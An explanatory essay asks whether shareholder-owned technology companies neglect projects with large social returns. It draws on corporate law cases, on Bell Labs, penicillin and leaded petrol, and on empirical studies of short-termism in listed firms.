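# Do profit-driven technology companies neglect social benefit, and can governance correct it?

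## What neglecting social benefit means, and what the law asks of directors

A business corporation is a company that shareholders own and a board of directors runs. The shareholders put up money and elect the directors, who hire the executives and decide, among other things, which products the company develops. A company whose shares trade on a stock exchange is called a listed company and must report its finances regularly. Business corporations built or sold much of the technology of the last hundred years. Critics say that answering to shareholders pushes them towards whatever brings in money, in recent decades often advertising, and away from work that would do more good. Defenders reply that a company usually makes money by selling people something they want. A version of this dispute led to a lawsuit in 1916, when two shareholders sued Henry Ford's car company for keeping its profits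 in the business and cutting its prices. People now have the same debate about companies that build artificial intelligence.

### Three complaints

The accusation that companies neglect social benefit usually combines three claims, and someone could easily accept one and reject the other two. The first is that companies skip projects whose benefits they cannot charge for. The second is that they pursue projects whose harms fall on other people. The third is that a stock market listing leads them to give up larger later gains to improve results sooner, which economists call short-termism.

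The private return on a project is what the company gains from it. The social return is what everyone gains, including the company, minus any harm the project does. An externality is a benefit or harm to people outside a transaction that the price does not reflect, such as smoke from a factory or the protection that one person's vaccination gives the neighbours.

Take a company with the money and staff for only one of two projects. Project A pays the company 10 now (millions of dollars, say), gives its users a further 3 on top of what they paid for, and costs outsiders 4. Project B gives other people 30. What B pays the company could vary:

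| Project | Company gains, in today's money | Others gain | Others lose | Social return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| B, paying 2 now | 2 | 30 | 0 | 32 |
| B, paying 12 in year eight, at an 8% discount rate | 6.5 | 30 | 0 | 36.5 |
| B, paying 12 in year eight, at a 2% discount rate | 10.2 | 30 | 0 | 40.2 |

B is better for the world in every version, but a company that cares only about its private return considers only the "company gains" column. If B pays 2, the company picks A. Even a family firm planning for its owners' grandchildren would do the same, because B brings no later payment.

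If B pays 12 in year eight, the choice depends on how patient the owner is. An owner who could earn 8% a year elsewhere divides 12 by 1.08 eight times and gets about 6.5, which is less than A's 10. An owner content with 2% gets about 10.2 and chooses B. The two projects tie at a rate of about 2.3%, so only a very patient owner would choose B.

The harm to outsiders is a separate problem. With these numbers, A is still better than doing nothing, because the total gain, after subtracting that harm, is 9. But if outsiders lost 14 instead of 4, A would leave the world worse off, and the company's own calculation would be the same.

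Each fault therefore needs its own remedy. Steadier shareholders or a founder whom nobody can dismiss might rescue the B that pays late, but they do nothing for the B that pays 2. For that B, either someone has to add more than 8, perhaps through a subsidy, a prize or a patent that lets the company charge for more of the 30, or some other body has to do the work. The usual remedy for the harm is a rule against it or a tax that makes the company bear the 4. Such a tax would cut A's private return to 6, which is enough to make even the 8% owner prefer the late-paying B. A remedy for one fault can sometimes help with another, but relying on this would be unwise. The table also gives what others gain as a firm 30, but a real board would have only a guess, and people often disagree about such guesses.

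Companies should also be compared with the real alternatives, which are unlisted firms, nonprofits and governments, because every institution looks bad next to an all-knowing planner who always picks B. An unlisted firm faces the same customers and prices as a listed one, so it has the same reasons to skip benefits it cannot charge for and ignore harms it does not pay for. Comparing the two therefore mainly tests the claim about impatience. A nonprofit can choose B, which pays 2, if donors cover the gap, but its managers must then please the donors. A government can tax the people who gain the 30 and use the money to fund B, but its officials face elections and have to guess the size of that gain, like everyone else.

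### Ford's cheap cars

Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully on their behalf. It is less clear what this duty requires. A popular explanation for the neglect of social benefit is that the law forces directors to maximise profit, and in a listed company, to maximise this quarter's profit. The case people usually cite for this view supports it only in part.

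In the year to July 1916 the Ford Motor Company made about $60 million in profit and ended it with nearly $54 million in cash and municipal bonds. It had paid out $41 million in special dividends since late 1911. Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the shares, announced that the special dividends would stop. Shareholders would get the regular $1.2 million a year, and the rest would go back into the business. The company would roughly double its factory, build a smelter to make its own iron, and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, although it already could not make enough cars to meet demand. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. The judges estimated that the company gave up at least $48 million in a year by cutting the price. Ford's testimony gave them the impression that he thought the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public.

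The trial court ordered a special dividend of about $19.3 million and banned both the smelter and the wider expansion. On appeal, in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court upheld the dividend but lifted the bans. The case is famous for the court's statement that a business company is set up and run "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". The court held that directors may choose how to pursue that profit but may not replace it with another purpose. Kawaguchi notes that lawyers still widely cite the case for this proposition.

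They less often quote the next page, where the court said, "The judges are not business experts." It added that companies often have to plan for a long future, that Ford Motor had a record of good management, and that the company could raise the price again at any time. The judges also left wages, working hours and prices to the directors' discretion. They upheld the dividend largely because the company could have paid the full $24 million cost of its plans at once and still had nearly $30 million left.

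Ford kept the cheap cars, the bigger factory and the smelter, and lost only the power to hold on to spare cash. The ruling is therefore weak support for a duty to maximise profit every quarter. Some legal scholars go further and treat the famous sentence as a passing remark that binds no later court. Ford's motives were also probably mixed. Roe (2021) points out that the company had a highly profitable monopoly and needed a lot of cash for its new River Rouge plant, which makes the case a poor test of how the law treats pure generosity.

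### Whom should managers answer to?

By the early 1930s the problem was now that large American companies had thousands of scattered shareholders who could neither watch the managers nor easily remove them. In 1931 Adolf Berle, a law professor at Columbia, proposed tightening managers' duty to those shareholders. He argued that managers hold all their powers only for "the ratable benefit of all the shareholders", meaning in proportion to what each one owns (quoted in Corporations and Health, *Should Corporations Serve Shareholders or Society?*, 2011).

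E. Merrick Dodd of Harvard replied the next year in *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?* (1932). He agreed that the law should stop managers from pocketing the profits, but objected to the idea that profit for shareholders was the company's sole purpose. He argued that the law permits and encourages business mainly because business serves the community. The law had long required innkeepers and carriers to give adequate service at reasonable rates, and by 1932 it regulated railways and power companies closely. Dodd thought public opinion was coming to see every large company as having "a social service as well as a profit-making function". He did not expect shareholders to lead the change, since many had never seen the property that produced their dividends. Managers would have to lead it if business was to become something like a profession.

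Berle (1932), whom some remember as the champion of shareholders, accepted most of Dodd's economics in his reply and said he had made the same argument himself in 1930. His objection was practical, because no mechanism existed to make managers serve the community and few of them were trying to. If their duty to shareholders were weakened before such a mechanism existed, managers would answer to nobody and would enforce their own claims. Berle would give up the emphasis on shareholders only in return for "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else".

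Berle seems to have had the stronger argument, at least on legal design. Dodd could say whom managers ought to serve but not who would sue them if they failed to. Later proposals to widen directors' duties have run into the same problem.

In *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) described the executive as an employee of the shareholders. He argued that an executive who spends company money on a social cause, beyond what serves the company, is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or workers and then deciding how to spend the proceeds. He objected on political principle, because in a democracy that is a job for elected governments. He also doubted that executives would do it well, because someone who is good at running a company has no special knowledge of how to fight inflation.

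Friedman's essay sets limits on the pursuit of profit, though these get less attention than its reputation for telling companies to do whatever is profitable. He says executives should make money while following the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". Business should increase its profits "so long as it stays within the rules of the game", by which he means open and free competition without deception or fraud. He doesn't object to a company improving its home town to attract good staff, though he dislikes the talk of social responsibility that tends to go with it. He also accepts that a sole owner can freely spend the firm's money on good causes. The essay does not favour short-term profit over long-term profit.

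How well the argument works depends on the rules. Friedman used the example of pollution, arguing that executives should not spend more on reducing it than the law requires or the company's interest justifies. In Project A, outsiders would therefore keep losing 4 until a legislature acted. *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation* (Yosifon, 2025) traces the dispute since then. Defenders of shareholder primacy, the view that directors should put shareholders' interests first, concede that companies will try to push costs onto others, and look to regulation to stop them. Critics answer that companies will lobby to shape the regulation. Defenders doubt that companies have any special advantage as lobbyists, and argue that even if they do, society still benefits overall because the system attracts investment. Much of this dispute depends on how well regulators resist lobbying,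 which legal theory cannot settle. Friedman's argument also offers little for the B that pays 2, beyond the conclusion that someone other than the company should pay for it.

### What Delaware law forbids

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its courts decide much of what directors may do. Under the business judgment rule, these courts do not second-guess informed, good-faith decisions by directors who have no conflict of interest. They presume that an ordinary decision meets this standard. A shareholder who sues must show that the directors were careless about the facts, acted in bad faith or had a personal stake, not just that another choice would have earned more.

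The rule protects a good deal of public-spirited behaviour. The Delaware Court of Chancery explained in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) that judges will not question a rational belief that charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular company culture will eventually benefit shareholders. Spending on other people has to lead to value for shareholders "at some point", but the court set no deadline. A judge would therefore be unlikely to overrule a board that chose the late-paying B over A and said it was building a business for the next decade.

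Directors have much less discretion when they sell the company. In 1985 the cosmetics maker Revlon received a hostile bid from Pantry Pride, a company led by Ronald Perelman. The board resisted at first, which the Delaware Supreme Court later found reasonable because Revlon's bankers had called $45 a share grossly inadequate. Then the bids rose past $50, a break-up became inevitable, and the board favored another bidder, the investment firm Forstmann Little. It accepted Forstmann's offer of $57.25 a share and in return promised not to deal with anyone else and gave Forstmann an option to buy two divisions for at least $100 million less than the bankers thought they were worth. The board liked the offer partly because Forstmann would support the price of some Revlon notes whose holders were threatening to sue. Pantry Pride raised its bid to $58 and asked the courts to block the deal.

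In *Revlon Inc v MacAndrews And Forbes Holdings Inc* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court held that once the company was for sale, its directors had become "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders". Before that point, a board may consider other groups if shareholders also benefit in some rationally related way. During an auction, it may not favour those groups at all. The rule is still in force. Faegre Drinker's *Revlon Duties* (2022), a law firm's guide updated in June 2026, tells boards to take reasonable steps to get the best available price when they sell control or break up the company. A board in that position cannot take a lower offer just because it thinks the bidder would treat the public better.

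The other limit concerns the reasons directors give for their actions. Craigslist, the classified advertising site, charged for a few kinds of listing and published the rest for free. Its founder Craig Newmark and chief executive James Buckmaster held most of the shares, and eBay had bought 28.4% in 2004. In 2008, after eBay began to compete with craigslist, the two men staggered the board's elections, issued new shares in a way that cut eBay's stake to 24.9%, and adopted a "poison pill", which makes it prohibitively expensive for any one buyer to build up a large stake. They defended the pill as a way to preserve craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths.

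As Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010) summarises the result, the court let the staggered board stand and cancelled the pill and the share issue. The judge, William Chandler, did not believe the story about culture and thought the two men wanted to punish eBay. But he also ruled on the principle. Directors of a for-profit Delaware company may not use a poison pill to protect a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization". They had chosen to form a corporation and had let in an outside shareholder, and the "Inc." after the name "has to mean at least that". (Delaware has since created the public benefit corporation for founders who want to write another aim into the charter.)

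Lawyers disagree about how far this goes. According to *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017), many commentators took the ruling as decisive proof that maximising shareholder wealth is the only lawful aim. Miller (2023), in *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation*, thinks the Delaware Supreme Court had already settled the matter in Revlon and another takeover case of the 1980s, and finds it shocking that eminent professors say otherwise. Even if Miller is right about the goal, boards keep most of their freedom in practice. Yosifon shares Miller's view of the goal but describes directors as having total discretion over how to pursue it. Directors with better legal advice rarely do what Ford and the craigslist directors did. According to an article in *AUBLR Volume 2 Issue 1*, they admitted that shareholder wealth was not their aim and made no serious attempt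 to connect their decisions to it.

The craigslist ruling also had narrower effects than its language suggests. Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for more listings, and he observed that the two men could keep the site as it was for as long as they held the majority. Neither craigslist nor the Ford Motor Company of 1916 was listed on a stock exchange. The duty to shareholders binds unlisted companies too, so it cannot by itself explain why a listed company would be more impatient than an unlisted one.

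### Where the pressure comes from

If courts forbid so little, most of the pressure towards profit probably comes from elsewhere. This is an inference from the case law, since no judge has tried to measure the other sources of pressure. Friedman described one of them. An executive who spends heavily on good causes lowers profits and with them the share price. The existing shareholders may dismiss that executive. If they do not, someone else can buy up the cheap shares and do so. The threat of a takeover puts pressure on executives long before anyone makes a bid, and once the board agrees to sell the company, it must seek the best price under the Revlon rule.

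Pay can have the same effect with no outsider involved. An executive who receives shares, or a bonus that depends on this year's profit, has a personal reason to prefer A, whatever the law would allow. The need for capital matters most for companies that spend more than they earn, because they have to keep going back to investors, who can refuse or set conditions. Judging how far these pressures make listed companies favor the short term requires evidence on investment and share prices.

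Ford and the craigslist directors were sheltered from nearly all of this pressure. They held the votes, so nobody could dismiss them or take over the company against their will, and their customers supplied the money. The remaining threat was a lawsuit by a minority shareholder, which forced Ford Motor to pay a dividend and stripped the craigslist directors of a defence against a future buyer. A chief executive who owns 1% of a loss-making listed company has the same legal freedom but far less chance of using it.

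## Technologies built by profit-seeking companies, 1925 to 2000

Throughout the twentieth century, companies whose executives were under pressure to make money produced a great deal of useful technology. Du Pont developed nylon, Kodak colour film, AT&T the transistor and Intel the microprocessor, and all four companies answered to shareholders. In *The Economics of Invention*, a survey of the research, the economist Richard Nelson (1959) concluded that the prospect of profit strongly motivates invention.

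Defenders of such companies can argue that the companies made useful things and that nearly all the benefit went to other people. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept 2.2% of the surplus from new technology since 1948, according to Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004). The surplus is the value to society above the cost of producing the innovations. Nordhaus reasoned that a company that kept the gain from a cheaper technique would show a higher profit, while a company facing competition would have to pass the gain on in lower prices. He estimated that innovators captured about 7% at first, and that competition then eroded about a fifth of the extra profit each year. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the work to major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny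 fraction.

Both sides of the dispute can use this number. Cafe Hayek (2018), a blog that favours free markets, stressed that about 98% of the benefits go to the general public. Marginal Revolution, another economics blog, linked the same figure to underinvestment in new ideas, but suggested that the desire for fame might partly offset this.

Suppose an invention costs 10 to develop, is worth 110 to the world, and brings the company 12 in revenue. The company gains 2 and everyone else gains 98. If development cost 13 instead, the company would expect to lose 1, so it would drop the project even though it would have left the world 97 better off.

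Nordhaus's 2% is an average across innovations that people actually made, so it doesn't show how much the share varied or what companies left undone. The variation matters more to the critics than the average does. If companies kept 2% of the value of every project, they would do too few projects but would rank them correctly, since the one that helped the world most would also pay them most. When the share varies, they pick the wrong projects, because a company can keep half the value of a minor gadget and almost none of the value of a scientific discovery.

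### Why some knowledge is hard to sell

The classic account of why the share varies is Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow treated invention as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth before seeing it, and after seeing it they have no need to pay. Any buyer can also copy it cheaply and pass it on. Patents only partly help. In Arrow's example, someone discovers through elaborate tests that a certain metal resists high heat. A patent might make users of that metal pay, but it would be much harder to charge another inventor who hears of the discovery and tests related metals.

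Research is also risky, and nobody can fully insure against its failure, because an insured researcher would have less reason to succeed. A large company can in effect insure itself by running many small projects, though Arrow considered this an imperfect solution. When a company does manage to charge for its knowledge, the price keeps out people who could have used it, even though sharing it with them would cost almost nothing.

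These problems are worst for basic research, whose results serve mainly as material for further research. Nelson had made a similar case in his 1959 paper *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*. Basic findings turn out to be useful in fields nobody predicted, so a company with a narrow range of products can use few of them.

In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of this but corrected two assumptions. He had thought that nobody could patent the results of basic research, but American courts had since allowed many such patents. He had also thought that basic scientists were indifferent to practical uses, but changed his mind after studying the transistor. The correction about scientists helps the defenders somewhat, since a company has more reason to pay for science that starts from its own technical puzzles. The correction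 about patents is less reassuring, because a patent on a scientific finding strengthens the incentive to look for it but also lets the owner shut competing researchers out of the field.

Arrow also considered whether a monopoly would have more incentive to invent, and mostly concluded that it would not. Suppose customers would take 100 units if the product were free and buy one fewer for each dollar of the price. Each unit costs $60 to make, and an invention cuts that to $50. In a competitive industry, the price is $60 and sales are 40 units, so an outside inventor can charge a royalty of $10 a unit and collect $400. A monopolist facing the same customers charges $80, sells 20 units and makes a profit of $400 before the invention. Afterwards it charges $75, sells 25 units and makes $625. The invention adds only $225 to its profit because it sells fewer units than the competitive industry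 and so saves the $10 on fewer of them. However, the comparison assumes that the outside inventor can collect every royalty, and Arrow accepted that a monopoly might find it easier to keep the benefits of its research.

He concluded that ideal investment in research would need money from government or another body that does not have to make a profit. But he was comparing companies with an ideal, and he saw that public funders would have trouble deciding how much to spend and whom to fund. He cited a colleague's argument that governments tend to avoid risky inventions and centralise too much.

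### How large is the gap?

A company's research can help other companies, which learn from it, or hurt them by taking their customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects in data on American firms by comparing which companies worked on similar technology with which sold in the same markets. To isolate cause and effect, they used changes in federal and state tax breaks for research, which alter what a company spends without making its ideas any better. The learning effect was much larger, and the social return to research was at least twice the private return. Small firms' research had a lower social return because more of it was in technological niches.

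The estimates that companies keep up to half the return and that they keep 2% are not directly comparable, because the two studies measured different things. Nordhaus compared the profit left after costs with everything society gained, while Bloom and colleagues mainly tracked effects between firms. Jones and Summers (2022) point out in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* that studies of this second kind largely miss benefits that appear in distant fields or much later.

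Jones and Summers tried to catch those benefits by treating the whole American economy as a single case. Imagine that everyone stops doing research for one year and then resumes exactly where they left off. The country saves a year's research spending, but it reaches every later level of income a year late. The benefit of each dollar of research is then

(g ÷ r) ÷ (x ÷ y)

where g is the yearly growth in income per person, r is the discount rate and x ÷ y is research spending as a share of the economy. With growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and research spending of 2.7%, a dollar of research brings $13.30 in today's money.

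That assumes research pays off at once and causes all growth, so they tried less generous assumptions:

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.30 |
| Benefits arrive after 10 years | $8.10 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| New ideas also need private investment in new equipment and buildings | $5.30 |
| Official figures overstate inflation by 1.1 points a year | $21.50 |

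Their cautious overall estimate is an average return of about $5 per dollar. The next dollar might return less, although they give reasons to expect a high return on it too.

The method is better than stories about famous inventions because it includes the failures. It is less helpful for judging companies. The spending includes research by governments and universities, so the result shows that research as a whole has high returns, but a company could still be choosing its research badly. The benefits are also mostly extra output, so if a product makes people ill, the calculation counts the harm only to the extent that they produce less.

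### Bell Labs

AT&T is probably the best example for defenders of profit-driven technology companies. It was a listed company with more than a million shareholders by the 1950s, and it paid for basic science for decades. Its research arm, Bell Labs, opened in 1925 and employed 6,000 people by 1950. Scientists there invented the transistor and the solar cell and founded information theory, the mathematics of communication.

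AT&T was also a monopoly. According to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), it owned or controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of the local ones. Its operating companies bought all their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. Regulators limited the return AT&T could earn on its investment but also made that return fairly safe. The company could expect subscribers to cover the cost of the laboratory, and no competitor could win them over by skipping the research and charging less. AT&T was also big enough to bet that a surprising discovery would be useful somewhere in the business.

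Even so, basic research was a small part of the work. Nelson (1962), in *The Link Between Science and Invention*, found that about 85% of the professional staff were developing particular devices and systems for the telephone network or the military. About 500 people did research, much of it with no fixed practical aim. The programme that led to the transistor began in 1946 and built on several generations of work by outsiders, including a quantum theory of semiconductors that the physicist A. H. Wilson published in 1931. The transistor also had its biggest effects outside the telephone business, most strikingly in compact computers.

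A lawsuit partly determined how widely other companies could use Bell's discoveries. In 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, accusing the group of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs, lobbied for AT&T, and a 1956 settlement let it keep Western Electric. In return, AT&T had to stay out of other industries and license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to everyone except three large electrical firms that already had agreements with it.

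Watzinger and colleagues measured what happened next by counting how often later patents cited Bell's. They compared 4,533 Bell patents with others from the same year and field that had attracted equally many citations before 1949. The two groups were cited at similar rates until 1954, the year AT&T first offered to license its patents as part of a settlement. Over the next five years, other companies cited the Bell patents 17% more. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, and large, old companies by only 6%. Citations are a rough measure of benefit, since a patent that cites another may do little good. But Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, also credited the lawsuit with helping the independent semiconductor industry to "really get started".

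Bell had previously charged royalties of only 1% to 6% of sales, so small firms may have struggled more with the bargaining than with the price. Free patents did not increase competition in Bell's own industry, where its operating companies still refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made. In the journal version, Watzinger and colleagues (2020) also report a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

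The case also partly supports the critics. A company with shareholders paid for excellent science, but its control of the patents kept others from making full use of the results.

### Penicillin

Companies joined the development of penicillin later. Alexander Fleming noticed a mould killing his bacteria at a London hospital in 1928, but for more than a decade no company turned the discovery into a drug. Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford used public and charitable grants to purify enough penicillin to test on mice in 1940 and on patients in 1941. Even the free-market Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* credits a university laboratory with the invention and part of the development.

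The Oxford team could make only tiny amounts of penicillin, and British manufacturers were busy with the war, so Florey took the problem to the United States in 1941. A Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, greatly increased the yield by feeding the mould a by-product of corn processing, and later found a better strain on a melon. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime research agency under Vannevar Bush, brought drug companies into the effort and organised trials on patients. The government also built some of the factories, gave tax relief on others, bought most of the output and allowed competitors to pool their findings.

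Companies then produced penicillin on a scale that neither Oxford nor Peoria could have managed. Pfizer, which already made citric acid by fermentation, grew the mould in huge tanks at a converted ice factory in Brooklyn. American production rose from about 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6 trillion in 1945, and the price fell sharply. Merck and Squibb had started work on penicillin before the United States entered the war, so companies might eventually have mass-produced it without the government. But public money had paid for much of the early research, and a guaranteed buyer removed much of the risk of building a factory. In terms of the earlier example, government support allowed a Project B that paid 2 to compete with Project A.

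According to the Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, Bush feared that the government's scientists would disperse in peacetime, and he wrote *Science, the Endless Frontier* in 1945 to argue for continuing the funding after the war. Cato traces his reasoning to Francis Bacon, who argued in 1605 that no individual could capture the full benefits of pure science.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking (igniting fuel at the wrong moment). This allowed more powerful and efficient engines, which benefited drivers. Alcohol also prevented knocking, but far more of it was needed, and no company could control the supply through a patent. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell the lead additive.

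In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, some after violent hallucinations. Ethyl suspended sales of leaded gasoline in 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated the danger to the public. After studying it for a few months, the committee found no good reason for a ban. It warned that harm might take longer to appear and asked for further government-funded research, but the government funded none. For the next forty years the leading authority on the subject was Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, whose laboratory the industry funded. Kehoe held that lead was naturally present in the body and did no harm below a certain level.

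The main challenge came from someone outside medicine, Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had measured the age of the Earth. He kept finding lead contamination in his samples, and in 1965 he argued that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as was natural. Kehoe and the industry disputed this. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered cuts to the lead in petrol in 1973, Ethyl sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the rules in 1976. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which new cars had by then, and this helped unleaded petrol spread. Americans' average blood lead level fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990.

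Short-term thinking cannot explain the harm from leaded gasoline, because its makers defended a profitable product for half a century. The harm was an externality, and many of those harmed were children. The choice of additive also shows how the share of a product's value that a company can keep affects what it develops. Alcohol had real drawbacks and might have lost to lead anyway, but a patent made lead a much more attractive business.

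### What the successes had in common

A list of successes can refute the claim that companies with shareholders never do patient or widely useful work, but it cannot show how often they do it, because whoever compiles the list chooses what goes on it. A critic could respond to nylon and the transistor by listing leaded petrol, asbestos and cigarettes, and neither list would include the useful projects that companies turned down. Jones and Summers raise the same worry about case studies of research, which may "pick winners".

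The cases are better evidence about the conditions under which companies benefited the public. Public money mattered in both successes. Governments and charities paid for much of the early work on penicillin, and Bell Labs did a lot of work for the military. Knowledge also had to reach competitors. The government used opposite methods to make this happen, suing Bell under antitrust law but letting the penicillin makers cooperate when that law might have stopped them. Monopoly income seems less reliable. It paid for science at Bell, but Ethyl also had patents and comfortable profits, and it spent some of those profits defending lead. Three cases can only suggest such a pattern, and plenty of useful products came from companies with no monopoly and little direct public money.

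After 1980, large American companies did less of the kind of science done at Bell Labs. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, tracked the decline up to 2006 by combining companies' accounts with their scientific papers, patents and acquisitions. Company scientists published less in a range of industries. The value attributable to a company's research fell, while the value attributable to its patents held steady. Arora and colleagues think a change in publishing habits is unlikely to explain most of the decline.

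Impatient shareholders may have contributed to the decline in corporate research, and economists have looked for their influence by comparing companies' patents before and after a stock market listing. But *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), an earlier version of a study of the decline, links it to globalisation and to companies narrowing their range of business. The second link fits Nelson's argument from 1959, because a narrower company can use fewer of the unexpected discoveries that basic research produces. Even a patient owner might therefore cut the laboratory. AT&T lost its local telephone monopolies when an antitrust settlement broke it up in 1984.

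Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the earlier study of American firms to 2015 and found that companies still benefited from one another's research about as much as in the mid-1980s. The social return on an extra dollar of company research was about three times the private return at the start of the period and about four times by the end. These figures cover all company research, most of which is not basic science.

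## Whether the stock market shortens companies' horizons, 1976 to 2026

In theory, a stock market listing should not shorten a company's horizon. A share is a claim on all the company's future profits, so investors who expect a research project to pay off in ten years should pay more for the shares today. Critics reply that investors know too little about companies' research to value it, and that managers therefore do less of it.

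### How an earnings target can cut research

Managers' pay is part of the explanation. In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed how managers behave when they own only a small part of the company they run. A manager with 1% of the shares who spends $100,000 of the company's money on a nicer office bears only $1,000 of the cost, while a sole owner would bear all of it. Their analysis became a standard argument for paying managers in shares, because a bigger stake gives them more reason to care what the company is worth.

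This works well as long as the share price follows the company's long-run value. But a company generally has to subtract research spending from its profit in the year it spends the money, while the results may take a decade. Most shareholders cannot judge a laboratory's work in the meantime, but they see earnings every quarter.

Suppose a company with 100 million shares is on course to earn $1.85 a share, and analysts expect $1.90. Ignoring tax, the manager can close the gap by cancelling $5 million of research. If that research would have brought in $8 million in today's money, the shareholders are $3 million worse off, but they see only that the company met its target.

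Investors may well suspect that companies trim spending to reach their targets, but the economist Jeremy Stein showed in 1989 that this suspicion does not stop the practice. If investors assume that every company trims, they treat a missed target as a sign of deeper trouble, so a manager who refuses to trim makes the company look worse than it is.

Finance executives describe much the same trap. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 of them and also interviewed 20 finance chiefs. One of the finance chiefs compared a missed target to a cockroach, because anyone who sees one assumes there are hundreds more behind the walls. The survey included a question about what the company might do if it looked likely to fall short near the end of a quarter:

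| Possible response | Listed companies | Listed technology companies | Unlisted companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| Delay a new project, at a small cost in value | 55% | 72% | 59% |
| Change accounting assumptions | 8% | 13% | 14% |

The executives also considered a project that would return 16% a year at a company whose capital cost 12%. The project would benefit shareholders but lower the current quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. On average, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still meet analysts' forecast, and at 59% if the project would make the company miss it.

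These answers to hypothetical questions do not show how much value companies actually give up. But people seldom make up behaviour that reflects badly on them, so the basic admission is probably true. The role of pay is less certain. One executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Among executives at listed companies, 77% cited managers' reputations outside the company, while only 40% said that meeting targets helped employees earn bonuses.

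Unlisted companies were just as willing as listed ones to cut research, which counts against blaming the stock market alone, though only 46 of the responses came from unlisted companies. About 70% of them said that meeting targets helped them avoid breaking the conditions of their loans, compared with 27% of listed companies. A company that leaves the stock market may therefore still face pressure from its lenders to meet targets.

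### What happens to inventors after a listing

The effect of a stock market listing is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the same company would have done without one. Comparing a company before and after it lists can mislead, since companies often list at the height of their success and might have done worse afterwards even if they had stayed private.

Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, used swings in the stock market to get around this problem. A company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time files its plans with the regulator, then looks for buyers. If the Nasdaq, a stock index dominated by technology companies, falls in the two months after filing, the company is much more likely to call off the sale. Such a fall has little to do with the company's own research. Bernstein could therefore compare companies that filed in the same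 year but faced different markets, almost as if chance had decided which of them listed. He also found that Nasdaq swings at other times did not predict a company's later inventions.

Bernstein studied nearly 2,000 technology companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, and judged the quality of their patents by how often later patents cited them. Listing cut that quality by about 40% over the following five years, but the number of patents did not change. In *Innovator's Dilemma*, a plainer account for the think tank Third Way, Bernstein adds that inventors were about 18% more likely to leave a company that listed, and that the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%.

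Newly listed companies made up for some of this by buying other companies. Almost a third of their patents over the five years came from these acquisitions, and these patents were better than those from their own laboratories.

Cautious managers are only one possible cause of the drop in quality. Early employees can sell their shares after a listing, and an inventor who owns a smaller slice of the company gains less from the next breakthrough. A company with fresh capital may also sensibly turn from inventing products to selling them. To test the influence of outside investors, Bernstein compared companies whose chief executive also chaired the board with companies that split the two jobs. A chief executive who chairs the board is usually harder to dismiss. According to Andrews (2013), in an article for Stanford's business school, the drop was much bigger where the jobs were separate. This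 supports the idea that investor pressure matters, though Bernstein (2011), in an early draft of *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, conceded that he could not rule out the inventors' own incentives.

Even if a listing makes one company less inventive, the whole economy may not suffer. Bernstein, in *IPOs and Innovation*, points out that an active market for new listings may encourage more people to start companies. Inventors who leave after a listing often start companies too. The study also measures the effect only on companies whose listing plans depended on the state of the market, so a company strong enough to list in any year might react differently.

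### Do listed companies invest less?

Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, compared investment by listed American companies with investment by unlisted ones of similar size in the same industry, using accounts from 2001 to 2011. Unlisted companies added buildings, equipment and other fixed assets worth 6.8% of their total assets each year, compared with 3.7% for listed companies. Unlisted companies' investment also responded about four times as strongly to improved sales growth, which the researchers took as a sign of better opportunities.

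The gap in responsiveness was larger in industries where share prices reacted more to earnings news, and there was no gap where prices did not react. This pattern is the study's best evidence for short-termism because it is hard to explain without some pressure from the stock market.

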